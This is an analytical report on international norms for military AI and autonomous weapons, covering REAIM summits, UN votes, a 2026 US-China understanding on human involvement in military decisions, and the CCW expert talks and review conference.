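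Governments did respond to breaches, but unevenly. After Iranian hackers disabled Albanian government services in 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations. Washington imposed sanctions and accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public, which is how critics are supposed to use a norm. Accused governments usually deny responsibility, which concedes that the act would have been wrong, but denial is easy when proof takes months. The norm's wording also leaves gaps, because it forbids damage but not hiding in a network to prepare for it. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese hackers had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks, ready to disrupt them in a crisis.

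In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi made a narrower promise that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

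The moratorium on destructive satellite tests has a cleaner record. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their return capsules. On 18 April 2022 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced that the United States would not destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. That December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge.

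Nobody carried out such a test in the three years after the American announcement, but this is fairly weak evidence that the norm holds. Between 2007 and 2021 China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, or about one every four years. If tests came at random at that rate, three years would pass without one about 45% of the time. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, because it had already shown in 2008 that its missiles could destroy a satellite, and most of the other 36 states that made it had no such missile to test. The two states most likely to test again, China and Russia, never made the pledge.

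Breaches of the moratorium are nevertheless easier to establish than breaches of the cyber rules. The moratorium forbids one act that everyone understands, and any country with good radar can see the debris. If Russia tests again, nobody will need to argue about whether a breach took place. The pledge bans one kind of test but not the weapons themselves, which may be why the United States was willing to go first.

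### The record on military AI

The campaign for norms on military AI began with broad agreement among governments and then lost its most important supporters. In February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. On the summit's second day, the United States published its own text, the Political Declaration. States that endorse the final version, released in November 2023, agree to review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of its most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives, train personnel not to trust them blindly, and keep the ability to switch them off. The February draft also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which was left out of the final version. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China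 and Russia had not.

The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more specific "blueprint for action", which restored the commitment on nuclear weapons. Of the 96 countries present, 61 endorsed it, but China declined. At the summit in A Coruña in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed.

| Text | Date | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
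| Political Declaration | Final text November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 of 96 attending | Yes | No |
| General Assembly resolution, committee vote | November 2024 | 165 in favour | Yes | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| General Assembly resolution, final vote | December 2025 | 167 in favour | No | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| REAIM recommendations, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of about 80 attending | No | No |

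The Political Declaration and the Seoul blueprint each won support from nearly a third of the UN's 193 members, the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink would start to look for a cascade. The next summit drew support from about 18%. Host governments can hope that more states will sign later, and supporters of regulation plan to meet again in Nairobi in April 2027, but the fall in support resembles what happened in the Granovetter group when an early follower dropped out.

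In the General Assembly, support for resolutions on military AI grew slightly between 2024 and 2025, but the United States moved from yes to no. In November 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first such resolution by 165 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 6 abstentions, as the United Nations reported in *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft encouraged states to deal with the risks and asked for a report on their views. A year later the Assembly adopted its second resolution, which set up the Geneva exchange of June 2026, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The US delegation objected that the text risked going down the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards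 global governance, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Counting votes would therefore have suggested that the norm was healthy just as its most capable supporter left. In October 2026 the American delegation went further and told the First Committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", PressAfrik reported. (Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all artificial intelligence.) On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in American weapons had not passed by November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times. If Legro is right about the influence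 of armed services, the new command's officers will have a say in what counts as proper use.

### Nuclear weapons: the strongest of the AI norms

Governments have come closest to a norm on the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of it. Biden and Xi followed in November 2024 with a statement that also called for prudence in developing military AI. An official Chinese summary echoed the statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, so both governments have put the one-sentence understanding in writing. A month later the United States Congress declared in a defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that launching nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

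The General Assembly tried to make this a rule for everyone, but most nuclear-armed states opposed it. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations lists six of the nine nuclear-armed states among the opponents: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Three of them had made a similar promise, but it concerned the decision to use the weapons, while the resolution covered whole systems and linked the demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons. The vote suggests that nuclear powers resist limits written by others even when they accept limits they write themselves, but not that any of them wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons.

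Even this norm may owe little to shared conviction if nuclear launch is a case of Harmony, in which each state would choose not to automate launch even without a norm. A real test would be whether a state that stood to gain from automating its launch still chose not to.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and reports of the last one, in Beijing in May, differ in an important way. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

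The US and Chinese governments' written accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in late September largely matched. The White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials described the same dialogue and channel, using the term "AI". They added that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Neither account included any limit on military use of AI. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going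 to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump announced the next day that the two would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when they would apply. The claim about military decisions came from Bessent, who told CNBC the same day that Trump and Xi had agreed on it.

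The Chinese account does not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Xi had said much the same in September. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

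Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but he worded the limit in three ways that would allow different things, as quoted in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

| What happens | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | "No major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" |
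|---|---|---|---|
| A computer launches a nuclear missile | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software starts a small cyberattack without approval | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A drone picks its own target in a battle that a general ordered | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| An officer approves each target within seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The broadest version of the agreement between Trump and Xi would rule out autonomous weapons, which both countries are developing. The narrowest would permit almost anything once a human had started the operation. No version would help prevent hasty approval of targets, because a person who clicks a button is "involved". TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation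 is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race for better AI, which he said the United States must win. A state can build the best AI in the world and still keep people in charge of it. But Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever machines recommend. Bode and Huelss described the same mechanism, and the wording so far would not prevent it.

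### Speed and breadth against vagueness

Norms spread quickly. The American pledge on satellite tests won the General Assembly's support within eight months. The Political Declaration gathered 58 endorsements in less than two years, while CCW talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue them until 2028. A quick, broad text can give officials in dozens of countries a shared vocabulary and help armies with little experience of AI write their own rules. Campaigners worry that such texts also delay binding ones.

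Vagueness buys much of that speed, and the price shows up in how much a signature reveals. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, short of the two-thirds it needs in the assurance game. If 90% of honest states would sign a vague declaration and 80% of dishonest ones would too, the rival's signature raises the estimate to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 63%,

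which is still too low. If the text were so specific that only 30% of dishonest states would sign, the same calculation gives 82%, and the government can safely hold back. The numbers are invented, but they explain why 35 signatures on a demanding text could be worth more than 60 on an easy one. They also explain why a vague promise from a rival president should move a general staff only slightly.

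Lack of enforcement matters most for a rule on drones, because the temptation to cheat is strong. Albania could break off relations with Iran because it had little to lose. Few governments would break off relations with the United States or China over a drone strike, and almost none would do so with an ally, so the likely penalty for breaking a norm on autonomous weapons is a statement of criticism.

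### Signs that a norm holds

A government can check whether a norm holds without waiting for a crisis. The strongest evidence is that a state gave up something it wanted in order to comply. Written orders are nearly as good, because an army that takes a rule seriously puts it into manuals, training and procurement contracts, where it constrains people's work. Other good signs are that states criticise their friends as well as their enemies for breaches, and that states accused of a breach claim an exception instead of rejecting the rule. The number of signatures is much weaker evidence.

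| Sign | 2015 cyber rules | No destructive missile tests on satellites | Humans decide on nuclear use | Humans involved in major military actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The states that matter agree on the wording | Yes | No, China and Russia voted against | The United States and China, in 2024 | No, only one side has described the limit |
| Outsiders could recognise a breach | Sometimes, often months later | Yes, from the debris | Probably not before a launch | No, nobody has defined "major" |
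| Domestic rules reflect it | Little public evidence | Public pledges by 37 states | American law since December 2024 | No published orders |
| A state gave up something it wanted | Not clearly | Little, since few could carry out such tests | Not clearly | No |
| Others reacted to breaches | Yes, with blame and some sanctions | No breach in the first three years | No known breach | Too early to say |

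On this evidence, governments keep to the nuclear norm, whatever their reasons. The cyber rules hold only in part, since states invoke them after the worst attacks and ignore them the rest of the time. The satellite pledge looks sound, but nobody has put it under pressure. The understanding Bessent described is one government's statement of what another thinks.

It could become more than that fairly soon. The easiest improvement would be for China to state the limit in its own words, and the most useful would be a shared definition of "major military actions." If the two armed forces also sign their promised memorandum on crisis communication and use the channel during a real accident, each will have some evidence of how the other behaves when a machine malfunctions. If American and Chinese officers instead start to describe a general's order to begin an operation as all the human involvement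 it needs, the limit will no longer have any effect, even though its wording will have survived.

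## How to extend an existing regime to military AI

States that extend an existing regime start with an agreed text and a meeting where they must explain what it means, both of which the understanding between Trump and Xi lacks. There are four main ways to extend a regime, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

| Route | Who decides | What changes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret humanitarian law as it stands | Each state for itself, occasionally a court | How officers and their lawyers apply rules that already bind them | States read the same rule differently |
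| Review new weapons at home | Lawyers in each defence ministry | A state may reject or modify its own weapon | Reviews are usually secret, and software changes after the review |
| Update export-control lists | A group of supplier states agrees the list, and each government issues licences | Foreign buyers need a licence | Some suppliers are outside the group, and software is easy to copy |
| Add a protocol to the CCW | All 128 parties by consensus, then each state decides whether to join | New legal obligations for states that join | Any one party can block it |

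### Interpreting the law as it stands

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that humanitarian law applies to every kind of weapon, including those of the future. Governments in the CCW talks accept that this includes autonomous weapons but disagree about whether humanitarian law is enough to govern them.

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made the best-known case for governing these weapons through the existing law of war. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, which would leave no obvious place for a ban to draw the line. They doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, and thought it might lead to more civilian deaths if machines turned out to aim more carefully than frightened soldiers. The law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks,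 whether a person or a machine carries them out, but Anderson and Waxman thought governments needed to do more. They wanted the United States to write detailed standards for its own forces and share them with allies, so that common practice would gradually give the old rules a more specific meaning.

The American government still argues along these lines. In a working paper of 4 November 2026 it recommended a non-binding text, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Russia takes a similar view of the law, and told a preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the UN's machine-generated transcript, *Seventh Review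 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that existing law applies, but argues that it is hard to obey when nobody can predict or limit what a weapon will do (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle above a road for 40 minutes and attack military trucks. The road is empty at launch, but half an hour later a bus full of civilians pulls up beside a truck. Under the same rule on proportionality, one army's lawyers might say that checking the road before launch was enough, while another's might say that someone has to judge the risk to civilians at the moment of attack. The ICRC therefore wants new law that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts other autonomous weapons.

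The talks support the ICRC's point that the law leaves important questions open. The American delegation told the September meeting that the experts had run out of time to agree on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, or on when a modified system needs a new review. This counts against simply declaring the law sufficient, though it doesn't prove that a treaty is needed, because a non-binding text could also settle what a rule means. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

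### Reviewing weapons at home

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States, India and Israel are not. The Pentagon has nevertheless reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. A reviewing lawyer who sees the design and test results can stop or change a weapon before any soldier uses it, which diplomacy cannot do.

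The weakness of Article 36 reviews is that each state judges its own weapons. A state does not have to publish the result, and only a minority of states have disclosed that they have a regular review procedure. Rivals therefore learn little from the reviews, which do almost nothing to raise p, the estimate of how likely the other side is to hold back.

Software makes the review harder, too. To be 95% confident that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 100 encounters, reviewers need about 300 test encounters without an error. A drone with a 1% error rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If programmers retrain the software the following month, the old result may no longer apply. Repeating the test after every change would be expensive, but skipping it would put a weapon in the field that the lawyers hadn't approved. Reviewers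 also learn little from the tests about how the drone will perform in places that look different from the test range.

States could improve the reviews without a treaty. They could agree on which changes to a weapon require a new review, or exchange review methods while keeping the results secret. India and the United States have both supported sharing national practice within the CCW. Sharing would help armies that have never reviewed an AI system, but a state that wanted to approve a dangerous weapon could still do so.

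### Updating export-control lists

Export controls aim to limit the spread of weapons. The main export control group for conventional arms is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, in which 42 states agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The lists are not legally binding. Each member writes them into its own law and decides which exports to license. The lists already cover military drones and many electronic parts, and members could add software that selects targets.

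The United States has tried something close to this on its own. In January 2020 its Commerce Department began to require licences to export certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, except to Canada. The department put the software in a temporary category meant to allow time to win other countries' agreement to similar controls. The rule was narrow because a broader one would have covered ordinary mapping software.

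Wassenaar also works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have struggled to agree on updates, and the United States and several allies have adopted matching national controls on some technologies instead. China, a major maker of drones, is not a member. Even a perfect list would not stop a state from using what it makes itself, and licences cannot control software already published online. Updating the list is therefore a reasonable way to slow down armed groups and poorer armies, particularly if the controls cover parts that are hard to make, but a poor way to restrain the major powers.

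### The model success: blinding lasers

Supporters of a new protocol most often cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, because states banned the weapon before any army had used it widely. Sweden and Switzerland first proposed the ban at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, but few governments were interested at first. From 1989 to 1991, the ICRC held a series of meetings of eye doctors, military officers and lawyers, and published their findings. Human Rights Watch later publicised American laser programmes.

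Since there were almost no victims to show, campaigners compared the lasers with poison gas, which had blinded many soldiers in the First World War and which people already found horrifying. States had already banned gas, so the comparison meant governments did not have to invent a new moral category. Campaigners also argued that blindness was worse than most wounds because it was permanent and left the victim dependent on others.

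In 1988 the US Army's lawyers concluded that using lasers against people was lawful. The Pentagon resisted a ban for years, partly because it feared the ban would affect its range-finders and target designators, which can damage eyes by accident. Meanwhile blinding lasers were becoming a danger to American troops, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering for sale a portable laser that could injure eyes from a long distance. That September, under pressure from members of Congress and campaigners, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations to prohibit them. The CCW's parties adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October.

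The text prohibits only the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and permits lasers that blind as a side effect. It does not provide for inspections. By May 2026, 111 states had joined, 日本時事新聞 reported.

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, because a laser needs a clear line of sight, works badly through smoke, and is rarely needed against a soldier who is close enough to shoot. This fits Watts and Crootof's argument that weapons with low military value are easier to ban. Since few wanted to use such a laser, the case is also weak evidence that the protocol has restrained anyone who did.

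### How far the laser precedent applies to AI

Perry's reversal is encouraging for campaigners because it shows that a power can drop years of opposition within weeks if the weapon is of little use to it and could hurt its own troops. A state can also agree to ban a weapon that its own lawyers found nothing wrong with, as happened after the 1988 review.

The comparison with gas is harder to repeat for autonomous weapons, because someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a remotely piloted one. Campaigners object mainly to how the decision was made, whereas the CCW grew out of concern about what weapons do to bodies and how widely they strike. Some autonomous weapons may be indiscriminate, as campaigners can argue, but others may aim more accurately than the artillery armies would otherwise use.

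Military value is the bigger obstacle, since armies that face jamming have good reason to want autonomous drones. A protocol modeled on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers would have to target something few armies want. Weapons with unpredictable effects are the best candidate, because commanders generally don't want them. But unpredictability is a matter of degree, which makes it harder to define than lasers specifically designed to blind. A broad definition could cover many systems that learn, and governments that want those systems would have a reason to object.

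### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's parties began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they created the group of government experts, and in 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies in full. Further progress depended on wording. At one of the earlier sessions, Russia and the United States objected to references to human control, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that supports a treaty.

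By 2022 both camps had written proposals. Six states, including the United States and Britain, proposed "principles and good practices", while Argentina and others called for a binding instrument (Reaching Critical Will). In 2023, 14 parties including Argentina and the Philippines submitted a complete draft protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The CCW's parties adopted neither approach. They told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025) without prejudging its nature, so the instrument could be a treaty or only advice.

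Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, gave delegates a draft known as the rolling text and revised it after each round. This let them debate its wording instead of repeating their positions. The group met for 30 days over the three years.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on the last day of their last session. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. The definition is close to the one in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), but it leaves out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. Decision-support systems therefore probably still fall outside it.

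The main contents, as 日本時事新聞 and the delegates described them, are:

- humanitarian law applies, and using these weapons lawfully requires human judgement and control;
- armed forces should operate the weapons under a responsible human command, with suitable limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation;
- people should be able to switch the weapons off or disable them where feasible;
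- states should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators who trust the machine too much;
- responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

Several delegations complained about what the group had removed. Austria said a few states had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final text dropped the references to reliability, predictability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a decision) that every earlier draft had contained. It also said the text failed to recognise that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba mentioned the loss of references to ethics. France said the text also lacked both limits on a system changing its own mission parameters and a rule on legal reviews of modified systems. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining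 Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers had already complained in January that the draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations.

Delegates disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France and Spain said the report combined prohibitions with regulations, but Cuba said the approach had disappeared. Both descriptions may be fair, because a text can list what the law already forbids as its first tier without forbidding anything more. In the ICRC's reading, the experts had only restated general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the content of any new prohibition or restriction.

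The unpredictable weapons that seem the best candidates for a ban like the one on lasers were therefore among the hardest to include. The ICRC noted that a ban on them had broad support but did not reach the final text. This counts against the idea that states will start with the restrictions that require them to give up the least, although some may have objected to the wording more than the aim.

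The text is still useful because it gives 128 states a shared definition, which the American delegation said they had long been unable to agree on. Armies can also use it now in their manuals and procurement, since they don't need a treaty to limit how long a drone may search for targets.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Four proposals and decisions show how far apart the parties were and where they ended up.

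| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
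| The conference's decision | An instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A clear majority at first backed Schialer's proposal, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty, but his account of the last two days is the most detailed.

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed, around every operative part of the proposal. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
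2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework treaty.
3. That night, supporters of a treaty accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
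5. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The decision uses the word "elaborate", though press reports differ. Løvold quotes the word from the decision, Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* also has it, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used it that morning, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, wrote that states had agreed to "develop" a pact. This is probably a matter of translation, since RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either "develop" or "elaborate". ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) wrongly reported "formal negotiations". 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted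 final document, confirmed that the mandate does not contain the word "negotiate".

In 2021 the parties had already asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022), so Russia gave up nothing by accepting the verb "elaborate" again. But the object of the verb has changed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. The experts now have to write the text itself and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

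They have 20 days of meetings to do it, ten fewer than they needed for the elements. The sessions begin on 1 March and 30 August 2027, and the report is due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028. Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, although Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately.

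### Where the main powers stood

A vote three weeks earlier provides the firmest evidence of governments' positions, because they had to record a choice. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

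Russia sees no convincing argument for new limits and opposed negotiation to the end. The United States also opposes binding rules, but accounts of its conduct differ. Løvold blames both countries. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, diplomats told the newspaper that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, since a delegation can work hard for a consensus that contains no obligations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted Lex International's list of the main opponents of negotiations in September, which included Israel and India. ABC Color listed Israel, Russia and the United States among those blocking binding rules in November. India told the September meeting that it wanted the experts to keep deliberating,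 and warned against stigmatising new technology.

China's position is less clear. Antena 3 listed it among the states that had expressed support for a new protocol or were open to one. But it abstained in October, and in September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The vote is better evidence than the reported openness, because China risks nothing by sounding open while others are sure to block a protocol.

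Antena 3 gave a contradictory account of Europe, reporting both that European states supported or were open to a new protocol and that Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law. The September transcript helps to distinguish the states' positions. Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol straight away, and Belgium and Ireland later co-sponsored the one-year plan. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with non-binding parts. France said the mandate could be for negotiations but was ready to accept another that everyone could support. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding, and Britain asked for a mandate with broad support. Britain, France and Germany were less committed to a treaty than Austria, but they did not reject one in their September statements.

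### What the consensus rule buys

The veto keeps reluctant powers in the talks. Singapore argued in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective unless the states with significant capabilities joined it, and Japan and South Korea also stressed the importance of having major powers present. But Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, blamed years of stalemate largely on states "weaponizing" consensus.

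Whether a consensus text achieves more than a stricter treaty without the reluctant powers depends partly on how many of the world's autonomous weapons those powers own. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, the reluctant powers will accept 2 at most and everyone else would accept 8. Each agreement's score is its strictness multiplied by the share of the weapons it covers. A consensus text scores 2 × 100%, or 2. A treaty without the reluctant powers scores 8 × 40%, or 3.2, if they own 60% of the weapons, but only 0.8 if they own 90%. The consensus text scores higher only if they own more than 75%.

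The calculation overstates the value of consensus in one respect. A state that lets a protocol pass does not have to join it, so coverage may be well below 100%. The calculation may also understate the value of consensus, because texts drafted with the major powers can influence their military manuals even if they don't sign. It is a separate question how much a treaty outside the CCW would influence states that refuse to join.

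The CCW's text allows slightly more than its practice suggests. Under Article 8, a majority of parties, if it numbers at least 18, can have a conference called on a proposed protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus. A majority could therefore use Article 8 to start talks over other states' objections, but those states could probably still block the protocol's adoption.

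The CCW has not added restrictions on any weapon for 30 years or adopted any protocol for almost 23, but the rule's record is often exaggerated. Antena 3 repeated a claim that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, which is wrong if it means any new law, because the parties adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Protocol V requires states to clear unexploded munitions or help clear them after the fighting, and to keep records of what they used. It does not ban or restrict the use of any particular weapon. The last new restrictions date from May 1996, when the parties tightened the protocol on landmines.

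### Signs that a forum has stalled

Slow talks can still make progress. The 2023 mandate produced an agreed definition, although it had looked like another delay. A government deciding whether to keep investing in a forum can look for more specific signs of a stall, several of which the CCW now shows.

- **States fight over procedure and never reach the subject.** On 12 and 13 November 2026, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants ended without adopting agendas. Russia had demanded limits on when observers could speak, mainly to restrain the European Union, as Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explained. The review conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure either, and could not carry out its formal review of how the convention was working.
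- **Meetings shrink.** The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A short meeting can mean that everyone agrees, but here they did not.
- **Drafts weaken as the deadline approaches.** This happened in September and again in November. It suggests that the blocking states are gaining from time pressure, because the majority would sooner accept a weak text than go home with nothing.
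- **A mandate repeats the last one in new words.** The 2026 mandate avoids this, since the experts must now draft an instrument, though it leaves the dispute over legal force where it was.
- **Supporters begin to economise.** Panama, which wants a protocol, proposed in September that if the experts received another mandate like the last one, they should meet for at most five days.
- **Members prepare to work elsewhere.** The head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged governments to start planning a parallel process before the review conference had even opened.

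The March 2027 session will provide better evidence of the forum's value than the speeches in Geneva. If the experts start from the September text and discuss specific prohibitions, such as one on unpredictable weapons, the forum is still doing useful work. If Russia again holds up the agenda, or the experts spend the first week debating what "elaborate" means, supporters of binding rules will have little reason to wait for the 2028 report.

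## When to negotiate a new treaty, and with whom

States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons can agree on a treaty and sign it outside the CCW, as two groups of states did with earlier treaties after CCW review conferences disappointed them. But a treaty cannot bind states that stay out, so its effect depends heavily on which states join.

A new treaty can follow one of two models. In a treaty of the willing, which can have a hundred members or more, states that already dislike a weapon give it up whether or not the military powers do. They hope the ban will stigmatize the weapon enough to influence the states that stay outside. In a treaty between rivals, which may need only two members, each side accepts a limit only because the other does, and each watches for cheating. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles, from November 1969 to May 1972, worked like this.

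### How willing states banned landmines and cluster munitions

Canada led the negotiations on anti-personnel landmines, known as the Ottawa process. Norway led the Oslo process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The two processes followed nearly the same steps.

1. **The existing forum fell short.** In 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. In November 2006 another refused to start negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions.
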